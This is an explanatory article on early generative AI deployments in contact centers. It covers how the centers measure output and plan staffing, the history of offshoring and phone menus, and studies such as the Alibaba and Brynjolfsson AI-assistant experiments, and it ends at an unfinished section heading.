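# What early generative AI deployments in contact centers reveal about later automation

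## How contact centers work and how their output is measured

A contact center answers a company's customers by telephone, chat, email or social media. The term has gradually replaced "call center", which dates from when nearly all the work came by phone. Some companies staff their own centers, while others hire an outsourcer, which runs customer service for many clients. *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed almost 2,500 centers in 17 countries and found that outsourcers ran a third of them and employed 56% of the workers. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* profile puts the occupation at about 2.7 million people in 2025, with a median wage of $21.53 an hour. Many of them work in contact centers, and others work in shops and offices.

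Contact centers were among the first workplaces to use generative AI, software that composes text or speech, on a large scale. They also log almost everything their employees do. Much of the earliest detailed evidence on AI at work therefore comes from them. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of how the work is done and how output is measured.

### One contact from start to finish

Suppose a customer phones a company about a duplicate charge on a bill. An interactive voice response unit answers with a recorded menu. It takes key presses or spoken words, reads out balances or flight times, and completes simple transactions. Roughly 80% of callers at many banks in the early 2000s finished there, according to Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of research on the industry. If a caller asks for a person, a call distributor picks a support worker by language,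 type of problem and training. Most of the industry calls these workers "agents", a word that now also describes software. If nobody suitable is free, the caller waits on hold, and some callers hang up.

Once connected, the support worker looks up the account and enters the correction while talking with the caller. After the caller hangs up, the worker may still have to write notes or process a refund, which the trade calls wrap-up. When the problem exceeds the worker's training or authority, the worker transfers the caller to a supervisor or a specialist, and some callers are transferred several times.

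Chat follows much the same route. On Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, a chatbot first looks up the customer's orders and offers solutions from a fixed set. If that fails, the customer moves to a support worker in the same chat window. The worker sees the order history and a searchable library of stock replies (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). Support workers there handle an average of 2.7 conversations at once, which is not possible by phone.

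### What the center measures

Handle time is the average time a support worker spends on one contact. On the phone, it includes talking, holding and wrap-up. It is easy to record and drives costs, but a manager can't tell from handle time alone whether a worker solved a problem quickly or brushed the customer off. In chat, it is also a poor measure of labor because workers handle several conversations at once. The average Taobao chat lasted about 466 seconds, but the worker was busy in other conversations for 181 of them.

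The resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the worker solves the problem, is meant to fill that gap, but someone has to decide what counts as solved. In the telephone era, supervisors listened to a random sample of calls and judged whether each would need further work, so the rate depended on a few calls per worker and the listener's opinion. Multiplying the resolution rate by the number of contacts a worker takes in an hour gives resolutions per hour. A worker who takes eight contacts an hour and solves three quarters of them scores six. Many studies of AI in contact centers use this number as their main measure of productivity. It is subject to the same doubts about what "solved" means, and it also depends on which contacts the worker receives, so a specialist who receives only hard cases will score below a beginner who resets passwords.

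Repeat contact measures whether a problem was solved by what the customer does, not by anyone's judgment. If the customer comes back about the same problem within a set period, the center assumes that the first contact failed. The rate depends on the length of that period. In one Alibaba experiment, 38% of chats led to a repeat contact within three days. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 43% within seven days in another, though the mix of chats also differed. The measure misses customers who give up or take their business elsewhere. Some customers also return because the first contact went well and they want something more.

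Customer ratings, usually on a scale of one to five, record how the customer felt. Few customers leave one. They rated about 15% of chats in the first Alibaba experiment and 17% in the second. In the first, 35% of the ratings given before the trial were a one or a two, but customers who didn't leave a rating may feel differently. A comparison between two groups of workers can still be valid if customers respond at the same rate in both, so both Alibaba teams checked that they did. The net promoter score comes from a similar survey and is the percentage of customers who would recommend the worker or company minus the percentage who would not. A score of 40 can mean that 60% would and 20% would not, or that 40% would and 0% would not. Customers angry about the product may also give the worker a low rating.

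Containment is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. The term comes from phone menus, and vendors now apply it to chatbots, with the same flaw. A caller who hangs up in frustration counts as contained, as My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate?*, a software vendor's guide, points out. The gap between containment and resolution can be very large. Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 73% used self-service at some point, but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. Even among issues that customers called "very simple", the share was 36%. The survey predates most of the AI now in use, so it is a poor guide to what current software can solve. The counting problem remains, and Gartner (2026) still warns companies against turning chatbots into "containment traps".

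### From handle time to headcount

Managers use these measures to decide how many people to employ. A center that receives 12,000 contacts a day with a handle time of 6 minutes has 72,000 minutes, or 1,200 hours, of work each day. Workers cannot spend every paid minute on contacts. If they spend 80% of their paid time on them, a share called occupancy, the center must pay for 1,200 ÷ 0.8 = 1,500 hours, which is 200 workers on 7.5-hour shifts.

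Centers leave that fifth of agents' time idle because contacts arrive at random, and with no slack the queue would keep growing. The standard formula, Erlang C, gives the chance that a caller has to wait, assuming that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up. With 10 agents and enough calls to keep 8 busy, 41% of callers wait. With 200 agents and enough calls to keep 160 busy, occupancy is still 80%, but fewer than 1% wait. Large centers can therefore run with less slack, and Gans and colleagues put the best of them at 90–95% occupancy.

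Their figure uses a narrower definition, which counts only the time when a worker is signed in and available. In their example, a center has enough calls for 95 people, 100 people taking them, and 200 on staff, because each worker spends half the day on breaks, training and other tasks. Occupancy is 95% by the trade's definition, although less than half of all working time goes to calls. The 200 workers in the first example are also a minimum, because peaks in demand, sickness and training push the real number up.

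### Why generative AI came here early

Labor makes up most of a contact center's costs, typically about 70% in rich countries according to Holman and colleagues, so even small time savings are worth money. Other kinds of office work are also expensive, but they lacked the contact center's millions of written or recorded conversations, many of them labeled with how long they took and whether they ended well. Developers could train a model on these conversations and see within weeks whether handle time had changed.

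The need for training also made contact centers attractive places to use AI. New support workers in the United States usually receive two to four weeks of training, and a 2007 survey found that they then needed 8 to 16 weeks to become proficient, depending on the type of economy. Many leave soon afterwards. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the study of an early AI tool that first drew wide attention to the sector, cites an industry estimate that about 60% of contact center workers quit or lose their jobs each year.

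That estimate is at the high end. Holman and colleagues found a typical turnover rate of 20%, ranging from 4% in Austria to 40% in India. But their figure describes the typical center, and most people work in larger and harsher ones. Two thirds of the workers held jobs classed as low or very low in quality, and centers that gave workers little discretion and monitored them heavily had turnover of 36%. More recently, MaxContact's *Workload squeeze*, a vendor's survey of 300 British decision makers, found a rate of 31.2%. Informa Connect's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), which summarizes an industry keynote, reports that 42% of centers lose more than half their staff in a year. A range of 30% to 60% seems fair for large centers, with outsourcers and high-pressure work toward the top.

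Estimates of what each departure costs vary even more. McKinsey's *Boosting contact center performance through employee engagement* (2018) gives $10,000 to $20,000 for training, recruiting and lost productivity. The academic survey's estimate of three to four months' pay falls within that range, at roughly $11,000 to $15,000 at current American wages. Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?* (2026) cites one calculation as high as $46,000, which is hard to believe as an average because it is more than a typical American support worker earns in a year. By McKinsey's estimate, 60% turnover would cost a center with 200 workers between $1.2 million and $2.4 million a year, so centers had a clear reason to buy software that could bring beginners up to speed faster.

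### AI assistants and AI agents

Companies have used generative AI in two different ways. One is an assistant that suggests replies or solutions to a support worker, who decides what the customer sees. The Taobao assistant that Ni and colleagues studied displayed a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution in a box hidden from the customer. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

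An AI agent talks to the customer and carries out the steps itself. Alibaba built one in May 2024 for standardized problems, which then made up less than 10% of its chats. A support worker supervised each of the agent's conversations. When monitoring software flagged one that seemed to be going wrong, the worker took over, which is called escalation. Workers could also step in on their own judgment. Other companies let their AI agents work unsupervised until the customer asks for a human.

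When support workers use an AI assistant, handle time and resolutions per hour still measure each person's work. Once an AI agent takes the easy contacts, the remaining ones are harder, so workers' handle time can rise even though they are working as well as before. Their numbers from before and after the agent's introduction are no longer comparable.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

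If handle time falls after a contact center adopts an AI tool, the cause could be a new product, a quieter season or more experienced staff rather than the tool. In a randomized field experiment, workers are randomly assigned to have the tool or not while ordinary work goes on. Alibaba tested its assistant this way over four weeks in early 2024, using ID numbers to divide 5,940 workers into 2,895 with access and 3,045 without. Random groups this large will have nearly the same average skill and share of difficult customers, so a clear gap that opens between them comes from the tool.

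Workers who have a tool do not always use it. In the Alibaba trial, they used a suggestion in about 22% of chats. Researchers therefore report both the effect of having access and the effect of using the tool. If access shortens the average contact by 10 seconds and workers use the tool in a quarter of contacts, each use saves about 40 seconds, assuming the tool does not affect the other contacts.

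Companies more often introduce software in waves, because licenses or training places are scarce. This staggered rollout lets researchers compare workers who have the tool with those still waiting for it. The two groups may differ from the start, since managers may send their best people first. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing changes in output instead of levels. If workers who got the tool went from 5.0 to 6.0 resolutions per hour, while the others went from 4.0 to 4.4 over the same months, the tool's estimated effect is the first group's gain of 1.0 minus the second group's gain of 0.4, or 0.6 resolutions per hour.

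A difference-in-differences estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the tool, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. When a rollout is staggered, the simplest calculation partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, so it will usually understate the gain if the early adopters are still improving. Newer statistical methods avoid this by comparing each wave only with workers who do not have the tool. The Alibaba teams combined random assignment with difference-in-differences, so they had to assume much less.

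### Output, staffing and employment

All of these designs measure output per worker, which is different from the number of workers a firm then needs and from employment across the sector. Public debate tends to confuse the three. The staffing example shows how much they can differ. In the table, occupancy stays at 80% and shifts at 7.5 hours.

| Situation | Contacts a day for support workers | Handle time | Workers needed |
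|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12,000 | 6 minutes | 200 |
| An AI assistant saves a minute per contact | 12,000 | 5 minutes | 167 |
| The same assistant, with 20% more contacts | 14,400 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| An AI agent resolves the easiest fifth, and the rest take longer | 9,600 | 7 minutes | 187 |

Output per worker rises by a fifth in both the second and third rows, but the firm needs 33 fewer people in one case and, because demand also grows, the same number as before in the other. Demand sometimes grows in this way because easier access brings in customers who would not otherwise have called. At the keynote that Informa Connect summarizes, 58% of contact center leaders predicted that AI would reduce their staff, yet the speaker said that most of the leaders he had met saw workloads rising. Those are impressions from an industry event, and staff numbers can fall even as workloads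 grow if output per worker grows faster.

One firm's headcount is also a poor guide to employment across the sector. A company that closes its own center and hires an outsourcer cuts its payroll, but the jobs move elsewhere, perhaps abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their study of a single firm cannot show effects on total employment or wages. Economists need payroll records or national statistics to measure those effects.

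The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of American customer service representatives will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, because it expects automated systems to gradually take over more tasks. It also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. The projected decline is about 14,000 jobs a year, roughly a twentieth of those openings, so employers could shrink the occupation at that pace by leaving some vacancies unfilled, without laying anyone off.

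## Offshoring, phone menus and scripted chatbots before 2020

Forecasts of decline in customer support work predate the Bureau's projection. From the late 1990s companies moved customer support to cheaper countries, and in 2006 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 42 to 56 million American jobs of all kinds could also move abroad. Over the same decades companies used recorded menus, and later chatbots, to handle more of their customers' routine questions. Offshoring and automation both changed support work a great deal, but far more people did it in 2019 than in 2000.

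### The move to India and the Philippines

Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to the company's own staff there or to a contractor. It suits support work because wages are the main cost and the customer never sees the worker. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Filipino call center workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of $2,866.

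Companies could not profit from the wage gap until international phone lines became cheap. A Filipino worker paid $700 a month for 160 hours of work costs about $4.40 an hour, $13.50 less than the American at $17.90. A line at 50 cents a minute would add $30 an hour and wipe out the saving, while one at 2 cents would add only $1.20. At these wages the break-even price is a little over 22 cents a minute. The price fell well below that once companies could send calls over data networks.

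Scripts also made offshoring easier. A script tells the worker which questions to ask and what to do after each answer, so a new employee abroad can handle a billing query without knowing the company well. Time zones were a smaller advantage. An American company could cover its own night with offshore staff on a day shift, but most of its calls came during the American day, when offshore staff had to work nights. At nine on a winter morning in New York, it is 7:30 in the evening in Delhi and ten at night in Manila.

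India was the largest call center employer at first. By 2007 there were already reports of rising pay and of shortages of skilled workers at its big technology contractors. The Philippines overtook it around 2011, by Rogelberg's account. According to a timeline by the news site Rappler, the founders of eTelecare opened what many Filipinos regard as the country's first call center in 1999. In 2001 the American company PeopleSupport moved its operations there, which brought 8,400 jobs, and the outsourcer Convergys opened two centers in 2003. The industry's share of the Philippine economy rose from 0.075% in 2000 to 2.4% in 2005.

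Headcounts for the following years come from sources that vary in quality. The early figures are from Usource's *Philippines BPO Employment Statistics (2022)*, a vendor's page that cites no survey. The 2019 figure is from the industry association, as reported by Cahiles-Magkilat (2020) in *IT-BPM industry revenue, headcount up in 2019*.

| Year | Workers in the Philippine outsourcing industry | Source |
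|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 525,000 | Usource |
| 2011 | 638,000 | Usource |
| 2013 | 900,000 | Usource |
| 2016 | just over 1 million | Rogelberg |
| 2019 | 1.3 million | Cahiles-Magkilat |

Employment growth slowed from about 22% in 2011 to 5.8% in 2019, when the industry added 71,000 people. Employment has kept growing since, and reached about 2 million in 2025. Usource and Rogelberg both describe some of these workers as call center staff, but the association's total also includes software, medical records and other back-office work. Support work was still the core of the industry. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2018) counted 851 outsourcing establishments in June 2016, and 96% of them did call center work.

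### Blinder's estimates

Blinder, a Princeton economist, thought offshoring would spread beyond call centers. In a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a job could move if the worker could deliver the service over a long distance with little loss of quality, regardless of the worker's skill or education. By that test, call center operators and scientists are exposed, while janitors and surgeons are safe. Blinder's first estimate, made by sorting whole industries, was that 30–40% of all American jobs were exposed.

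In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) replaced this with a count by occupation. He and a research assistant read the task descriptions of 817 occupations in O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor, and asked up to three questions about each. The first was whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, the job cannot be offshored. If not, they asked whether the worker has to be physically close to the rest of the work unit. A data entry clerk does not, so that job is highly offshorable. A factory worker does, so they then asked whether the whole unit has to stay in the United States. A factory can usually move abroad, but a shipping department cannot.

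Each occupation then received a score from 0 to 100. The scores only rank the occupations, so a job scored 90 is easier to move offshore than one scored 45, but not necessarily twice as easy.

| Class | Score | Occupations | Workers in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Programmers, telemarketers |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Most factory jobs, credit analysts |
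| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Nurses, taxi drivers |

Blinder was unsure which jobs to count as offshorable, so he gave three estimates. His two most offshorable classes made up 22.2% of American jobs. Counting jobs down to a score of 37 gave 25.6%, and counting everything above 25 gave 29%, or 37.8 million jobs. He leaned toward the upper half of this range. The estimates covered jobs that could move abroad within "a decade or two", and he stressed that only a fraction of them would.

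Blinder found it hard to score customer service representatives for offshorability because some work entirely by phone, others travel to meet customers, and the occupation is spread across almost every industry. He divided its roughly 2.1 million workers into four equal groups, a split chosen for convenience rather than measured, and gave them scores of 94, 70, 38 and 25 or less. With a cutoff at 37, three quarters of the occupation, or about 1.55 million people, held jobs that could move offshore. Telemarketers, who work only by phone, scored 95, and airline and hotel reservation clerks scored 94.

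Two people made the scores by judgment, so Blinder tested them by hiring a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two lists agreed on whether a job could move at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%, a little below the "roughly 80%" he gives in his text. Among the occupations that both lists counted as movable, the rankings matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. A mechanical index built from O*NET's ratings did much worse, at 0.16, partly because O*NET does not distinguish talking to a customer by phone from talking face to face. The mechanical index is less credible than Blinder's list because it ranked telemarketers 208th, while his list ranked them 8th of 259 occupations.

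Blinder's total held up better than the individual scores. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, asked households about their work and had professional coders rate the answers. Every version of the measure classified about 25% of American jobs as offshorable. Other forecasters had counted different things. The research firm Forrester predicted that 3.4 million service jobs would actually leave by 2015. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that 11% of private service jobs worldwide could move to developing countries within about five years. Blinder's figure was higher partly because he looked further ahead.

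### What had happened by 2019

A decade later Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, compared the scores with what had happened to the jobs. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), he matched 414 occupations to census data and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its growth. The result held when he gave large occupations more weight or left out those with very low scores.

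The raw job counts also show far smaller losses than people feared in 2007. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes figures from Ben Casselman of *The New York Times* on 26 highly offshorable occupations in Ozimek's data. Over ten years, 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next most offshorable class of occupations had gained more than 1.5 million.

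Ozimek did find a strong link between the scores and working from home, which had grown most in the jobs Blinder rated easiest to move. Blinder was right about which work no longer needed an office, but many employers responded by hiring people elsewhere in the United States. Upwork makes its money from remote work, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the data on jobs and working from home came from the Census Bureau.

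This refuted Blinder on one point. His scores had no correlation with the government's job projections for 2004 to 2014, so he doubted the projections and thought highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the government expected, but they did not. His main estimate is harder to judge, since he never said how many jobs would leave, and Ozimek's data end about halfway through Blinder's "decade or two".

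Job growth is also an imperfect test of offshoring, because an occupation can send a third of its work abroad and still grow at home if demand rises fast enough. Few office jobs moved abroad on the scale of customer service, yet the United States had about 2.1 million customer service representatives in 2004 and about 2.7 million in 2025. The two counts may not cover quite the same jobs, but that can't explain all of a 30% increase. The American number would probably have been higher without offshoring, but headcounts don't measure the difference.

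Part of the explanation is that companies that expand abroad often expand at home too. In *Do multinational firms export jobs?*, Oldenski (2019) found that most American firms that increased their offshoring were also hiring more people in the United States. Workers with less education and more routine tasks were the most likely to lose jobs or pay, and many support workers fit that description. Some people can lose their jobs even while their occupation grows. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2019) used data on individual workers to estimate that growing service imports from China and India raised the rate at which exposed workers became unemployed by 0.9 percentage points and cut the earnings of those who stayed in their occupation by 2.3%.

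Much of the work stayed onshore, partly because some of it requires a visit to the customer and partly because language and familiarity matter. Ozimek reports that American clients on Upwork hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, and that many of them value a shared culture and language. That evidence is about skilled freelance work, where quality matters more than price, so it probably overstates the protection that support workers had. The growth of the Philippine industry also suggests that their protection was weaker, because its workers' good English was one of its main selling points.

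### Menus, speech recognition and scripted chatbots

Some calls went abroad, and phone menus handled others without a person. A touch-tone menu is a tree of recorded questions in which each key press picks a branch. The tree has to stay small because callers must listen to the options. A menu with four options at each of three levels can lead to 64 endpoints. If each option takes four seconds to read out, a caller who listens to every list spends 48 seconds reaching one. Designers therefore put the most common requests in the tree and left the rest to people.

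Speech recognition let callers say what they wanted. Simpler systems compared the sound with a short list of expected phrases, such as "balance" or "lost card". More advanced ones transcribed whole sentences and used a statistical model to pick the most likely request. This shortened the menu tree but added two chances of error, because the software could transcribe the words wrongly or match a correct transcript to the wrong request. If each step works nine times in ten, nearly one caller in five ends up in the wrong place.

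Phone menus spread anyway. According to DMG Consulting, an industry consultancy, they are the second most common form of self-service, behind the web, though many companies' systems had barely improved in five to ten years despite the availability of better speech software. At some banks in Gans and colleagues' survey, 80% of callers finished in the menu. Without it, these banks would probably have needed less than the fivefold increase in support workers which that share implies. People check a balance more often when it takes a minute and can be done at midnight, so some of these calls would not have been made without the menu. The 80% also includes callers who gave up.

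Rule-based chatbots brought the same method to text. The developer writes a list of topics, each with its own keywords and a fixed reply or series of questions. A message like "where is my parcel" matches the delivery topic, but a message saying that the wrong parcel came and the refund went to a closed account matches two or three topics and fits none of them. Developers can't write a rule for every combination, and each new rule has to work alongside the old ones.

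Around 2016 Microsoft, Facebook and Google promoted assistants that would read a customer's calendar, work out the travel dates and book the hotel, but they did not work as promised. Olive Huang, an analyst at Gartner, told Fortune (2019) that the software had become good enough for simpler tasks, such as booking a room when asked. She also said that companies were willing to try again partly because call volumes were rising quickly.

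Taobao's scripted chatbot still left a lot of work for people. In 2024 the company had about 38,000 support workers handling what the chatbot could not solve. These workers also followed scripts, which Wang and colleagues describe in their Alibaba study as decision trees with set replies and recommended actions for common situations. The scripts were evidently not enough to replace the workers. Someone still had to work out which branch a muddled message belonged to and notice when none of them fitted, and no rule-based system could do that reliably.

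### Replacing a phone menu with voice AI

It was hard to tell from vendors' claims whether better software would change this. One of the few careful tests before generative AI took place at a large Chinese telecommunications company, which replaced its phone menu with a system that let customers state their request in ordinary speech. Lingli Wang, Ni Huang and colleagues, a separate team from the Alibaba researchers, analyzed the change in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*. Theirs was a natural field experiment, in which the customers did not know that anyone was studying them. The company had assigned customers to the new system by the last digit of their phone number, which is effectively random. Numbers ending in 1 or 7 went to the AI from December 19, 2018, while those ending in 3, 5 or 9 kept the menu for another three weeks.

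With the AI, calls got longer and complaints fell. The researchers had expected more customers to ask for a person, because callers could now do so by speaking instead of searching the menu for the right key. Their first analysis, from 2020, found no significant increase in these requests. The version published in 2023 found that customers at first spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often, but both effects faded, while the fall in complaints lasted.

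For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced users, but for complex ones they fell only after customers had learned how to talk to the system. The gains were largest for older customers, women and people who had used the old menu a lot.

When the software misheard callers, the benefit reversed, and complaints and requests for a support worker increased. A company will therefore overstate its savings if it counts only the calls its software understands, because misheard calls take up a worker's time as well as the machine's.

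Complaints are a narrow measure of service. *Does Customers' Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, examined 285,106 conversations with the voice system from February 2019, the month after it had fully replaced the menu. The study shares an author with Wang and colleagues and appears to describe the same company. Only 1,665 conversations, or 0.58%, led to a complaint. A language model classified each conversation by the customer's emotion. Extrapolated from the study's sample to all conversations, about 1% of customers who sounded negative complained, against 0.6% of those who sounded neutral and almost none of those who sounded positive. Because 84% of conversations were neutral, nearly nine in ten complaints came from customers whose words had shown no annoyance. A fall in complaints therefore reveals little about the other 99% of callers,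 including whether the system solved their problems.

Wang and colleagues did not report in either version of their study that customers asked for support workers less often than they had with the old menu. Calls that reached a worker became longer during the trial, possibly because the software was handling more of the simple ones.

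## The first large generative AI assistant, 2020–2021

The Chinese phone system spoke directly with callers. In the fall of 2020, an American software company took the more cautious course of giving its support workers an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the rollout, publishing a draft in 2023 and the final paper in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They estimate that the assistant raised resolutions per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among new and less skilled workers and almost none among the best.

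### The company and its support workers

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name it, but a prompt in their appendix refers to the support team of Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software. The company employs some of its support workers directly and hires the rest through four outsourcers. The data cover 5,172 workers, 89% of them outside the United States and most of those in the Philippines. The study is therefore mainly about the offshore workforce that had developed over the previous two decades.

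These workers do similar jobs, answering technical questions by chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, compared with less than eight on Taobao, and workers spend much of that time finding out what is wrong. Half the chats concern payroll, taxes or account access. Rarer ones involve problems such as deducting child support from an employee's wages. The company assigns each chat to an available worker without sorting by difficulty, so no one resolves fewer chats per hour because of being assigned mostly hard ones.

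Workers earn an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour and the share of chats resolved. Managers estimated that bonuses make up 20–40% of take-home pay. Managers also meet each worker weekly to review a few chats, and their advice is often no more specific than to reduce handle time.

### How the assistant worked

An outside vendor built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had learned to write general English by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The vendor then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on past support chats labeled with facts such as how long each took and whether the worker solved the problem.

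This training gave more weight to chats by workers whom the company rated as top performers. Top performers tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids time spent fixing the wrong problem. A rule for when to ask another question is hard to write, but a model can learn this from examples. In a final round of training, the vendor steered the model toward replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documents, and away from unprofessional language.

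During a chat, the assistant used the whole conversation so far to show the worker suggested replies and links to the company's internal technical documents. For example, a customer might be unable to track an employee's hours on business trips. If the customer mentioned earlier that they use the premium version, the feature should work and the worker has to look for a fault. If they use the standard version, they need to upgrade. A rule-based chatbot that matches keywords in a single message would not distinguish these cases.

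As on Taobao, workers were free to edit or ignore the suggestions. The model offered none when it had too little training data on a topic, and even on a normal day, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions. When the assistant made one, workers copied it or typed something very similar 38% of the time.

### Why access came in stages

After a small pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the assistant mainly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two of the vendor's employees taught these sessions, and they had to fit them around other full-time duties and several time zones. The company had also limited the budget because the technology was expensive and almost untested. Training stopped once the company had used up its licenses, and new workers then got access only when someone with a license left.

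Managers in each office chose who attended training. They tried to send members of the same team to different sessions, because customers would have waited much longer if a whole team had trained at once. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had the assistant in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

These bottlenecks were useful to the economists because, for several months, some people on a team had the assistant while others doing the same job did not. The economists had data on 3 million chats from September 2019 to June 2021, including 1.2 million by 1,636 workers who had access at the time. Another 3,517 workers never got access.

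### From a 47% gap to a 15% effect

Workers with the assistant resolved an average of 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never had it. This gap overstates the assistant's effect, because the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it.

Comparing them with their own earlier results gives 2.5 against 2.0, a gain of 25%. This is still too high, because support workers without the assistant also keep improving during their first eight to ten months. The mix of questions also changes with the calendar, for example in tax season. To separate the assistant's effect from these other influences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a difference-in-differences regression:

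y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

- y_it is the number of resolutions per hour by worker i in month t.
- δ_t is a separate number for each month. It absorbs whatever raised or lowered everyone's output in that month, such as tax season.
- α_i is a separate number for each worker. It absorbs lasting differences in ability, so the regression compares workers with their own past.
- AI_it is 1 if worker i had the assistant in month t and 0 if not. β, the number the economists wanted, is the change in resolutions per hour that comes with access.
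- X_it records how many months worker i had been in the job, and γ measures how much output normally changes with experience.
- ε_it is everything the other terms leave out.

The estimate shrinks as the regression includes more controls. With controls only for month and office, β is 0.47 resolutions per hour, or 24% of the 1.97 that workers averaged before they got access. Adding worker fixed effects (α_i) lowers it to 0.37, or 19%. Adding experience lowers it to 0.30, or 15%, the figure in the published article.

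All this assumes that workers with and without the assistant would otherwise have improved at the same pace, and the evidence on that is reassuring. *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* (2023), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the draft, includes a month-by-month chart based on one of the newer methods for staggered rollouts. In the ten months before access, the difference between the groups stays close to zero. It jumps to about 0.3 resolutions per hour in the first month and levels out just below 0.6 after three months.

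The vendor updated the model during the rollout, at most once a month. Workers who joined late, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. More data did not make the assistant noticeably better within this period.

In the 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 14%, although their estimate of 0.30 resolutions per hour was the same as in the published article. They divided this estimate by the average for the whole sample, about 2.2, which includes the months when workers already had the assistant. The published article divides it by the average before access, which is better because a percentage gain should be measured against what workers achieved without the tool.

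### Faster chats and more of them at once

Resolutions per hour can rise because each chat takes less time, because workers handle more chats at once, or because more chats end with a solution. Handle time fell by 3.7 minutes from an average of 43, or about 8.5%, which makes room for only about 9% more chats per hour. Chats per hour rose by 0.37 from 2.4, or about 15%, so shorter chats can't explain the whole increase.

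Most of the rest of the increase came from workers handling more chats at once. Before they had the assistant, workers finished 2.4 chats an hour, averaging 43 minutes each. That is 103 minutes of chat per hour, or about 1.7 chats at once. With the assistant, they finished nearly 2.8 chats an hour, averaging about 39 minutes each, or roughly 1.8 at once. The figures for simultaneous chats are rough estimates based on averages.

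The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change, so almost all of the gain was in speed. Workers could have become faster by brushing customers off, but the resolution rate would probably have reflected some of that, because an algorithm calculates it each month from the text of the chats and whether customers contact the company again.

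### Customers and working conditions

Customer satisfaction did not change. The company surveys a random selection of customers after their chats, and workers' net promoter scores from these surveys averaged about 80. The assistant's estimated effect was a fall of 0.1 points, and the margin of error makes a change of much more than one point in either direction unlikely.

Customers became more pleasant when workers had access to the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of each side's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers averaged 0.14 over the whole study, and access to the assistant raised their score by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, which is a large change for a measure of this kind. The workers' own tone, which averaged 0.89, barely changed because the company already trained them to be unfailingly polite.

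Customers wrote more warmly but gave no better ratings. One possible reason is that they responded in kind to sympathetic messages but still judged the worker by whether, for example, the payroll went through, and the share of problems solved had hardly changed. The score of 80 also left limited room to rise.

The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager also fell, by about 0.9 percentage points. The economists describe this as a drop of almost 25%, which fits the average of 3.8% in their results table, but their text gives a baseline of about 6%, which would make the drop about 15%. They counted requests because they had no data on how many chats went to a manager.

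Workers with the assistant were less likely to leave their jobs, though this is the least reliable of the results on working conditions. Among those with less than six months' experience, the chance of leaving in a given month was about 10 percentage points lower than the 25% baseline. In *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Brynjolfsson guesses that workers enjoy the job more when customers like them and they can solve problems faster.

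There are several reasons to doubt the size of this effect. People leave a job only once, so the economists could not compare each worker before and after getting the assistant, as they did for productivity. They acknowledge that managers may have given the assistant to workers they expected to stay. The comparison group of workers who never had the assistant also includes anyone who quit before their turn for training, but leaves out the months that trained workers put in before they got access. This makes turnover without the assistant look higher than it was.

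The study's measure of worker turnover also looks wrong. The average monthly departure rate in this analysis is 28.8%. Across its 17,902 monthly records, that comes to about 5,150 departures, almost one for every worker in the study. The data seem to count each person's last recorded month as a departure, even if they still had the job when the records ended. The assistant may have led some new workers to stay, but the reported 40% reduction in their turnover is too unreliable to use for planning.

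### How well the estimate holds up

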